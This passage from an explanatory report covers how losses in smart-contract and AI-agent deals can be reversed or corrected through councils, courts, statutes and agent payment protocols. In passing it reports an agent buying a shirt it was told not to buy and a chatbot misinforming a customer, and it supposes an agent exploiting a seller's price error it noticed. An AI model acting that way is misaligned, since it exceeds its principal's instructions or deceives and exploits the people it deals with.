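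Capozzalo and Russo propose letting users choose between networks with no council able to intervene and networks whose council acts only under published rules. A rule might allow a freeze only when recognized analysts trace the money to someone under sanctions, and cancel the freeze automatically if token holders do not approve it within a fixed time. Several replies to the council's report also asked for published criteria. Such rules would make abuse easier to see, but like any contract they would be incomplete. Somebody must still decide whether the tracing is convincing, and the next emergency may fit none of the rules. The example rule would not have covered the Parity wallets, because no thief was involved.

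### Who gets rescued

Losses are more likely to be reversed when they are large or the victims are well connected, but neither guarantees it. The DAO held 14 per cent of all ether, so a large part of the community had a direct interest in getting it back. Parity's wallets held only about 0.5 per cent. The ether locked in them was worth more in dollars than the ether stolen from The DAO, and its owners were among the best-connected people in the field, but voters still refused to rescue it. The 2025 theft from Bybit was far larger in dollars, yet Noda reports that Ethereum's community quickly rejected talk of reversing it.

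Connections may help more when other companies also stand to lose, as Aave did after the KelpDAO theft. Travers Smith reports that a relief fund for that theft had secured more than $300 million by 30 April from Aave's community and more than a dozen other projects. The fund compensated victims without forcibly changing anyone's balance, but it depended on donors with a strong interest in ending the crisis.

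The smallest loss among these cases, Flow's $3.9 million, was about 80 times the median profit in the *CyberChainBench* collection, and it threatened the network's own currency. Small rescues are harder to find. Some surely go unreported, such as when an administrator pauses a program and refunds a few customers, so the gap between reversed losses and typical ones is probably smaller than it appears in public records. But an intervention that needs nine council members, a team of engineers and a seven-week vote takes about as much work for a $1,000 loss as for a $71 million one.

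In the computing purchase, B would therefore have little hope of getting a council or a network's validators to recover the $500 it thinks A owes. It would also have no theft to report, because the program followed its terms. A reversal meant to help somebody else could still hurt B. If A had paid B for a day's computing and the network then rolled back six hours, as Flow planned to do, B's payment could disappear after its machines had done the work.

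## What courts and statutes can correct

B can still sue. It supplied 50 of the 100 hours before the outage, but the program refunded A the whole $1,000, so B might ask a court to make A's principal pay for the computing A received. A court can order a person to make a second payment that offsets the first, even though it cannot edit a blockchain.

The program's payment still matters because it determines who holds the money during the case and who has to sue. If A's principal has disappeared, B could win the case and still collect nothing.

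### What B could argue

Contract law varies between countries, but most legal systems have some version of these rules:

| Rule | When it applies | Whether it would help B |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | The parties disagree about what they agreed. | It would if the agents' messages showed that they meant A to pay by the hour. The court could then treat the program as a faulty record of the deal. |
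| Mistake | A party was wrong about something basic, and usually the other side knew or should have known. | Probably not, since B could read the refund line. It might if B had typed $100 instead of $1,000 and A had noticed. |
| Fraud | One party deceived the other. | It would if A had caused the oracle to report too few hours. |
| Unconscionability | One party exploited another's serious weakness to get an unfair deal. | Probably not, if B's principal is an ordinary business. |
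| Unjust enrichment | Someone gained at another's expense without a legal basis. | Perhaps, if A has usable results. But a valid contract that allows the gain usually defeats the claim. |

If B wins, the usual remedy is damages, a sum meant to put B in the position it would have been in after proper performance. A court can also issue an injunction, which orders someone to do something or to stop doing it. An injunction could prevent a payment that somebody still has the power to stop. Once the program has made the payment, B needs an order against whoever has the money.

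B's main difficulty is the claim that the code is the whole agreement. If that is true, A owes nothing, because the program did exactly what both sides accepted. Courts have rarely had to rule directly on this claim, but several have come close.

### Quoine and what the programmer knew

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is one of the most detailed judgments on contracts between programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using software that needed little human supervision. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but did not update its own trading program to match, so the program could no longer read prices from other exchanges. Because this program normally supplied most of the orders on Quoine's exchange, the exchange gradually ran short of orders.

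B2C2's software based its prices on other traders' orders. Maxime Boonen, the director who designed it, had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether for times when there were too few orders. On 19 April, Quoine's system wrongly flagged two customers as people who might be unable to repay their loans, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades. It would have received about 12 bitcoin at the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether.

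Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was "irreversible". Quoine relied on a risk statement, posted separately on its website, that allowed it to cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the court found that the statement was not part of the contract.

Quoine also argued that the trades rested on a mistake. That argument depends on what the other party knew, but nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. Quoine wanted the court to imagine the traders meeting face to face just before the deal. Four of the five judges refused, because the parties had chosen to trade through programs and had not agreed on a final chance to review the terms.

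The majority instead examined what the programmer, Boonen, knew from when he wrote the program until the contract was formed. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the fallback price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of this. The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The majority accepted that finding and added that he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events" to know of the mistake.

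The majority also held that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the trade. The contracts were therefore valid, which defeated the claim of unjust enrichment. Quoine was liable for breach of contract, but B2C2 lost a separate claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust for it.

The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let Quoine undo the trades. He gave more weight to how people reacted when they saw them. The next morning Boonen sent Quoine an email with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Mance thought a court can set a contract aside when both sides recognize a fundamental mistake as soon as they see the result and undoing the contract would not harm anyone else. The majority thought the email showed only what Boonen knew afterwards, and that a man who had planned to exploit such a mistake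 would not have reacted that way.

A trade can become harder to reverse within hours if the assets are resold. B2C2's software had already sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Nobody argued that those sales should prevent a reversal, but in another case the later buyers might have a strong claim to keep what they bought.

The court looked beyond the code to the website's terms and Boonen's reasons for writing the program as he did, but it let the programs' result stand. Quoine might have won if its terms had clearly allowed it to cancel trades made at absurd prices. Someone who writes a program specifically to exploit another party's error would be in a weaker position than Boonen.

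The majority's test may work poorly for agents built on language models because it assumes a deterministic program, which the court stressed cannot develop its own responses. A language-model agent might notice that a seller has left a zero off a price and hurry to accept, even though neither its developer nor its principal foresaw the error. If only the humans' knowledge counts, the principal could profit from a mistake that its agent recognized. A court could avoid this by treating the principal as knowing what the agent recorded in its reasoning, but the court in *Quoine* did not have to decide that. Mance's approach would cause less trouble because it depends on what people think once they see the trade.

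### Whether taking advantage of a program is fraud

US prosecutors have tried to punish people who profited from programs in ways the code allowed. Their cases show how much fraud law depends on finding a false statement.

Avraham Eisenberg inflated the price of a token and used the paper profit to borrow from Mango Markets. A jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud, but on 23 May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, overturned all three convictions. He overturned the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place. According to Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025), prosecutors linked the case to New York through a firm with staff in Manhattan that worked for one of the exchanges Eisenberg traded on, and through a Mango investor in Poughkeepsie who had tried to withdraw tokens. The judge found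 that neither link placed an essential part of the offences in the district.

Judge Subramanian acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because the evidence did not show that he had made false representations to Mango, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025). DL News reports that the judge also noted that no terms forbade what Eisenberg did. The ruling left the Justice Department to decide whether to retry him on the two commodities charges.

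The decision gives only limited support to "code is law", the idea that anything the code permits is lawful. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) explains that a platform's code can help define what its users expect from one another. But Eisenberg also bought tokens on other exchanges to push up the price, and the judge assessed those purchases by their effect on the wider market, regardless of what Mango's code allowed. *Mango Markets Guilty Conviction Overturned on Appeal* (Bathgate, Stansfield and Sohail, 2025) also concludes that the decision does not endorse "code is law".

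A second prosecution failed for a similar reason in November 2026. In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno made $25 million in 12 seconds at the expense of other traders who used bots. Prosecutors said the brothers lured the bots into a trap by exploiting a flaw in MEV-Boost, software that most Ethereum validators use. The defence called it a legitimate trading strategy. A jury could not agree on a verdict in 2025.

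On 16 November 2026 Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers. *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, states that she found no evidence of a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement important enough to matter. She also noted that the brothers had not traded on a regulated market whose rules prohibited their conduct. But she said the question was not whether they had acted rightly, "or even whether it violated uncharged crimes".

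These rulings expose a gap in fraud law's protection of coded agreements. A program that pays anyone who meets its conditions may not require a promise or a statement of fact, so a person can take its money without lying. Adding ordinary language can help close the gap. If A's program came with a text in which B promised not to exploit errors in the code, and B then exploited one, a court could consider the broken promise. B might have committed fraud if it never meant to keep that promise.

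Neither acquittal determined who should have the money. Criminal charges require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while a victim who sues usually faces a lower standard of proof and can rely on grounds other than fraud.

### Programs that nobody can change

In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, a US appeals court considered whether the government could sanction a program itself. The case concerned Tornado Cash, a mixer, which is a service that pools many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot easily trace who paid whom. The Treasury sanctioned it in 2022 for allegedly helping criminals, including North Korean hackers, launder money. A group of users challenged the inclusion of programs that nobody could alter or remove.

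The Treasury's power extended to "property" in which a foreign person had an interest. According to BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, the trial court had sided with the government, accepting that the programs were property and that the organization behind Tornado Cash had an interest in them because they earned it revenue.

The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed that decision on 26 November 2024. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024), the court held that nobody could own the programs because nobody, not even their creators, could exclude others from using them. The Treasury's definition of property also covered contracts and services, but BakerHostetler's *Victory for Tornado Cash as Court Rules Sanctions Were Unlawful* (2024) reports that the court found the programs were neither.

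Despite that last finding, an agreement carried out by a smart contract may still be a legal contract. The case concerned a public tool under a sanctions law and involved no parties like A and B, who agree on a price and on work to be done. If A and B used an unchangeable program, a court could still decide what they owed each other.

However, the court could not usefully order anyone to change the program. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) distinguishes programs that an operator can update or disconnect from those that nobody can alter. An operator with that power can obey a court order, but may also face legal duties that it could avoid by giving up the power. The law could therefore encourage some developers to remove the controls that make errors easier to correct.

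### Orders that somebody has to obey

After the theft from Binance on 29 October 2026, the exchange obtained a worldwide freezing order by 18 November from the courts of Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial district with its own commercial courts. The order covers assets worth up to $6.5 billion. Malinga (2026) reports in *Binance secures order to freeze stolen $6.5bn crypto* that the law firm Gibson Dunn called it potentially the largest publicly known order of its kind.

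The thieves were unidentified, so Binance served legal notices through the blockchain on about 26,000 wallet addresses (Halvorsen, 2026, *Binance wins $6.5B worldwide freeze served on the blockchain*). This makes it possible to notify someone who has no known name or address, but it does not make that person obey. The thieves still control any bitcoin and ether that only their keys can move.

The order is more useful against companies. CoinLab's *Abu Dhabi court* (2026) reports that the order requires 18 firms, including the token issuer Circle, to keep stolen tokens frozen, and that the court set a further hearing for 1 December. According to Basis Desk's *Binance Wins Abu Dhabi Court Order to Recover Frozen Hack Assets* (2026), another AI-written article, these firms held about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets and had wanted a formal order before returning them. That is a little under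 half of what the thieves took.

The companies had frozen most of this money within an hour of the theft, about three weeks before the court order. The court was too slow to stop the money from being moved, but it could give the companies legal grounds to keep it frozen and later return it. A freezing order does not itself return anything, as The Rio Times' *Binance Wins US$6.5B Freeze in Abu Dhabi* (2026) points out.

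A court order also led to a change in the plan to repay victims with the ether that Arbitrum's emergency council took from the KelpDAO attackers. Such an order would have had little effect while the attackers held the ether, but once the council had moved it, identifiable people had a say in where it went next, and a court could influence them.

Recovering the money by technical means helps the victims but also has a drawback for them. Anyone who can persuade a court that they have a better claim to the recovered money can get it, so a technical rescue can start a legal dispute.

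### Statutes that require a stop button or recognize code

Legislators can require the means of correction in advance. Article 36 of the EU Data Act, which began to apply on 12 September 2025, covers smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements. Sellers of these programs, and businesses that deploy them for others, must include a way to stop or interrupt them. The programs must also keep records that people can audit later, and they must be consistent with the agreements they carry out.

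Under the consistency rule, code cannot be the whole agreement, because the program must match terms outside it. But Article 36 covers only agreements to make data available, so it would probably not apply to the computing purchase. A stop button also cannot reverse payments that the program has already made. And a program that nobody can change, like those in *Van Loon*, could meet the stop requirement only if its makers had built in a way to stop it.

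In November 2025 the European Commission proposed deleting Article 36 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU rules on technology. The deletion takes effect only if the European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopt it.

The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in July 2024, covers a much wider range of agreements. It is a template for national legislation and binds nobody until a country enacts it. Under the model law, a contract is not invalid merely because it is written in code or because no person reviewed what an automated system did. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the system's actions count as those of the person who uses it for that purpose.

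The model law also covers unexpected actions by an agent. Suppose A's agent has always paid about $10 an hour and suddenly offers $10,000. B cannot rely on the offer if A could not reasonably have expected it and B knew, or should have known, that A did not expect it. This rule applies whether or not the software is deterministic, and it would protect A in the clearest cases. It would help less with a bad deal that looked normal to B, such as one in which A's agent bought the wrong kind of computing at the usual price.

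### Claims against an agent's principal

An AI agent is not a legal person and cannot own money or be sued, so B has to bring its claim against A's principal. Courts have long held people to contracts that their machines made. The Singapore Court of Appeal cites an English case from 2007 in which insurers let software issue policies on their behalf. Each policy bound the insurers even if they did not yet know it existed.

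The same reasoning applies to statements. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Cases are harder when an agent exceeds its instructions. A's principal may have told A to spend no more than $500, but B could not see that limit. With human agents, courts often hold the principal to the deal if the principal's own conduct made the agent appear to have authority. Applying this rule to AI agents would protect B and give A's principal a reason to set spending limits in software that the agent cannot override. The principal would also pay for some errors it tried to prevent. It might have a claim against the company that supplied the agent, but the supplier's terms may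 limit that claim.

Even a strong claim may not be worth bringing. Suppose B would spend $150 to sue for its $500, with an 80 per cent chance of winning and a 75 per cent chance of collecting if it wins. Its expected recovery is $300, so it gains $150 on average by suing. If A's principal is abroad and the case would cost $2,000, B should give up even if it is certain to win. If the same principal owed $500 on each of 100 deals and B could combine them in one case, the expected recovery at the original odds would be $30,000, and suing would be worthwhile. Private arbitration could also reduce the cost.

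Delay is another problem for agents that trade in seconds. The Singapore appeal judgment came almost three years after the trades, and the Peraire-Bueno acquittal more than three and a half years after the trades in that case. Urgent orders are faster, but Binance's still took about three weeks, and Binance had far more money for lawyers than B would have.

B also has to know whom to sue and where. The parties can settle this when they make the agreement by identifying their principals and naming a court and a governing law. If A's agent used an anonymous wallet, B could serve notice on the wallet, as Binance did, but A's principal could ignore it.

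## Systems that join code and language for AI agents

B's lawsuit would be easier if the agents had recorded who their principals were, which text they accepted and who would decide a dispute. Several companies are building systems that do some of this for agents, and the systems are at different stages. Shodai has a production version of its software for agreements. The Legal Context Protocol and Google's Agent Payments Protocol are published standards that businesses can adopt. GenLayer, a network where language models rule on disputes, planned further tests and security audits before its launch. Circle's panel of AI and human arbitrators is only a plan.

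### A logo sold under a text and a program

On 18 June 2026, Shodai and ClawBank, which sets up companies, bank accounts and wallets for AI agents, announced what they called the first Ricardian contract signed by agents. ClawBank's founder, Justice Conder, said he gave the two agents one goal, which was to find another legal entity and buy or sell something. The agents chose a logo, and their contract had a single milestone.

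Unchained's *ClawBank and Shodai say two AI agents have signed the first Ricardian* relays the companies' account that the agents negotiated the scope, price, deadlines and acceptance terms, then signed through an ordinary e-signature service. *ClawBank and Shodai Ship the First Ricardian Contract Signed Between Agents* adds that the signed document contains the address of a Shodai program, which tracks the stages of the deal. The seller submits its work to the program. Acceptance triggers payment, and rejection leads to whatever escalation the contract provides.

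Neither account gives the price, the wording of the contract or the escalation procedure. The deal involved no dispute. Both agents came from ClawBank and were incorporated in Ohio, so it did not test how strangers in different countries would manage such a deal.

Shodai's documentation makes weaker claims than the announcement. According to Shodai, its agreements "do not claim legal finality or fully autonomous enforcement", and no value moves without signed input from an authorized party. In the computing purchase, the program could wait for A to confirm B's hours before paying. This would protect A from a false oracle report, but A could refuse to confirm hours that B had supplied. Unless the agreement let somebody else sign instead, B would again depend on A's honesty.

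### Proof of what the parties accepted

The American Arbitration Association and the software company Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol on 24 June 2026. A seller puts a file linking to its terms at a standard address on its website. Before paying, the buyer's agent retrieves the terms, calculates their hash and checks it against the one the seller quoted. The hash then goes into the payment record, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. Ricardian contracts also use a hash to show which text applied.

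Parties can add a signature, a governing law and a method for settling disputes. With these, B could prove that A had accepted a text promising "a fair part of the price", even if A later produced a different text. But the protocol doesn't determine how many hours B delivered, why its machines stopped or what share is fair, and it doesn't handle the money. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* says that the protocol "does not make an agreement enforceable".

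To get a remedy, the parties have to connect the protocol to something else. Integra's version connects it to the association's arbitrators, whose awards are enforceable in more than 170 countries, according to the Legal Context Protocol site. The Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E* notes that no binding authority establishes whether an agent accepts published terms on its principal's behalf merely by going ahead with a purchase. A signature makes consent easier to prove, but consumer law can still override the terms.

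Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records what the buyer's principal authorized. If the principal will be away, they first use a trusted screen that no language model controls to approve a set of limits. The agent later assembles a purchase and signs it with its own key. The seller and the payment provider check the purchase against the limits with deterministic code, and both issue receipts. If A's principal had set a limit of $1,000, these checks would reject a $1,200 purchase.

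They would not help with B's outage, which happened after A had paid. The signed limits and receipts could serve as evidence, but AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* leaves dispute resolution outside its scope.

Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer, the agent's provider and the payment service may all have accurate records, but nothing in them connects the charge to the instruction. AP2 could prevent this particular purchase if the retailer required a signed authorization, because the user never signed one.

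A mistake in the limits themselves is harder to catch, since the shopping agent drafts them. If a user asks for a shirt to wear to a funeral and approves a limit that mentions only a shirt under $30, a bright orange shirt passes every check. *ADRP* (2026), a proposed extension to AP2, points out that proving an agent took certain actions does not prove that they satisfied its principal.

In *Agentic Protocol Fragility*, Massar considers AP2 sound for a single transaction but objects that its authorizations do not carry over to returns, warranty claims and chargebacks, which may come months later and through a different company.

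Two proposals from September 2026 would add a remedy. Under the newer version of *ADRP*, principals would sign an arbitration agreement when they deploy their agents. An agent could flag a dispute, but only its principal could file one, and the ruling would direct an escrow program to release, refund or split the money. *PACT* (Sharma, 2026) would require the parties to an agent contract to state who is financially liable for undelivered results, and would pass that liability down to subcontractors. Both are individual drafts, not adopted standards.

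### Networks where models give the ruling

GenLayer does more than keep a record, because its programs can query language models and act on the answers. A program for the computing purchase could hold the $1,000 and query the models about whether B could have prevented the outage and what part of the price is fair. A GenLayer founder told DL News that the network picks five computers at random, each running a language model. One proposes a ruling and the others vote on it.

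Any participant can appeal by posting a bond. New validators then join the original ones, with the number doubling each round until a majority agrees or every validator has taken part, according to GenLayer's *Appeals Process*. Appellants receive a reward if they succeed and may lose their bond if they fail. After the appeal period ends, the result is "permanent and irreversible", according to GenLayer's *Optimistic Democracy*.

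GenLayer's founder gave the challenge window as 30 minutes when the network was still in private testing. GenLayer's *Finality* gives no figure, but states that the window is longer for programs that use language models. A user can skip the window by paying for every validator to check a transaction at once, unless an earlier ruling that used a model is still open to appeal. If an appeal overturns that ruling, the network has to recalculate later transactions that may depend on it.

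The documentation does not describe a human reviewer at any stage. Additional validators can outvote a faulty or dishonest one, but they may not correct a misreading that most models share. In Arbel and Hoffman's experiment, all six models shared some misreadings.

In July 2026, 27 companies, including GenLayer and the exchange OKX, announced Internet Court. *Internet Court aims to become the legal infrastructure for agentic commerce* (Cartagena, 2026) describes it as an open standard for payment, escrow and disputes between agents. The agent instructions that Heurist (2026) listed in March used a test network. If both agents agree on the outcome, the program settles immediately. Otherwise, a jury of models on GenLayer rules for one side or returns "undetermined".

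That last option lets the jury say that a text has no clear answer, but the parties then need a rule for where the money goes. The verdict also has to cross a bridge from GenLayer to the blockchain that holds the agreement, so a forged verdict could release money, as a forged message did at KelpDAO. Internet Court's legal standing is unresolved, and COIN360 reports that no jurisdiction had been identified.

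Circle, which issues the dollar token USDC, is considering a panel of human and AI jurors or arbitrators for its Arc blockchain. In an interview published on 17 October 2026, its chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, outlined a system in which the panel would assess disputed work before any payment. He also mentioned staking, which generally means that participants put down deposits they can lose. EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes* notes that he did not present the system as available. The outline does not specify whether the human arbitrators could overrule the AI ones.

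Some parts of these systems exist as demonstrations. In a sample program from Arc, a buyer puts USDC into escrow and a freelancer uploads the finished work. An OpenAI model compares the work with the agreed criteria, and the program then releases or refunds the money. Arc (2026) also showed the ERC-8183 standard running on its test network.

### When the text and the program differ

The documents for these systems contain no rule for cases in which the program and the text give different results, so the parties would have to write their own. Other basic points are also missing:

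| System | Which version governs | Who can pause payment | Time to object | Can a human overrule the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawBank and Shodai's contract | Not stated | Not stated, but no money moves without a signed input | Not stated | Not stated |
| Legal Context Protocol | Left to the parties | Nobody, through the protocol | Left to the parties | Yes, if the parties choose a human arbitrator |
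| AP2 | Not stated; the checks use the signed limits | The seller or payment provider can reject a purchase | None in the protocol | Not through the protocol |
| GenLayer | Not stated | Not stated | 30 minutes, according to a founder | No human stage described |
| Circle's plan | Not stated | Payment would wait for a ruling | Not stated | Humans would take part, but their powers are not stated |

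Suppose the program in the computing purchase refunds the whole $1,000, while the text entitles B to a fair share of the price for 50 usable hours. If the program governs, the result is quick and certain, but A gets $500 of computing for free. If the text governs, B has a claim to $500, but neither side can treat any payment as settled, because the other may argue that the text meant something else.

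The parties could instead agree that the program determines who holds the money for now and the text determines who finally owes it, with a deadline for claims. B would then have to collect from A, which may have disappeared. It would be better to return to A only the $500 that both sides agree on and keep the rest in escrow until somebody rules on it. This gives up some certainty, but only about the disputed part.

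A hash or an address can link an agreement's text to its code, but it does not ensure that the code does what the text says, even if neither changes. If an administrator can replace the code at the address, the text the parties signed may also point to a different program from the one they read.

### What the safeguards cost

Escrow secures the buyer's promise to pay better than the seller's promise to deliver, and it leaves the seller short of cash until the program pays. Somebody must also have the power to release the money. Circle's *Refund Protocol* gives this power to an arbiter who cannot take custody of the funds. This should limit theft, but the arbiter could still favour one side.

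The cost of a delay before settlement depends on how much money is waiting. AGIRAILS, an escrow service for agents, allows a dispute window of one hour to 30 days, and its documentation, *Transaction Lifecycle*, uses two hours in its example. A seller that earns $1,000 a day would have about $83 waiting with a two-hour window and $30,000 with a 30-day one. But two hours may not be enough for A's principal to notice a problem, let alone check whether the results of a simulation are usable. A's agent could check sooner, if the principal trusts it to recognize a bad result.

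Caps on spending work without anyone judging a dispute. Circle's Agent Stack, a set of tools launched in May, lets users limit what an agent's wallet can spend, and AP2's signed limits can do the same for a purchase. A cap also limits the loss from a flaw in the code or a mistaken judge. But an agent cannot commit its principal to anything above the cap, so B would have to wait for a person to approve a bigger deal. Splitting the job into ten payments of $100 avoids the wait, but then A can abandon the job after any of them. AP2 guards against an agent spending one permission several times by forbidding it to present the permission again unless the previous attempt was rejected.

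Sending disputes to a person is the slowest safeguard, but it may be necessary if the winner needs a court's help. In *The Silicon Arbiter*, Evans (2026) concludes that under the current Federal Arbitration Act, US courts cannot enforce an arbitration award made without human involvement. A program that holds the money can still carry out a model's ruling, but if the loser already has the money, the winner may need an award that a court will recognize.

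The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator started with construction cases. The parties confirm that it has understood their claims, and human arbitrators step in once it starts drafting an award, according to the association's *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*.

People don't always review carefully what they approve. In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Greenwood and Stern call human oversight a safety net that adds friction and delay, and note that many users barely skim the terms they accept. An arbitrator who hears both sides should do better than a user clicking through approvals, but costs far more.

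Having a person review disputes costs too much for the smallest payments. *ClawBank and Shodai Ship the First Ricardian Contract Signed Between Agents* reports that Coinbase's x402, a payment system that agents use, handled 75.41 million transactions worth $24.24 million over 30 days in May. The average was about 32 cents. If one transaction in 1,000 led to a dispute and a person could settle each for $50, the reviews would cost $3.8 million a month, or 16 per cent of the money paid. The Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* guidance therefore recommends checking delivery before or around payment for small, frequent deals, and reserves escrow for large ones.

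These figures count only payments. The makers' documents don't give the number of objections, appeals or overturned rulings, so the makers support their designs with arguments rather than evidence from past disputes. Heurist's listing for the Internet Court instructions showed four installations.
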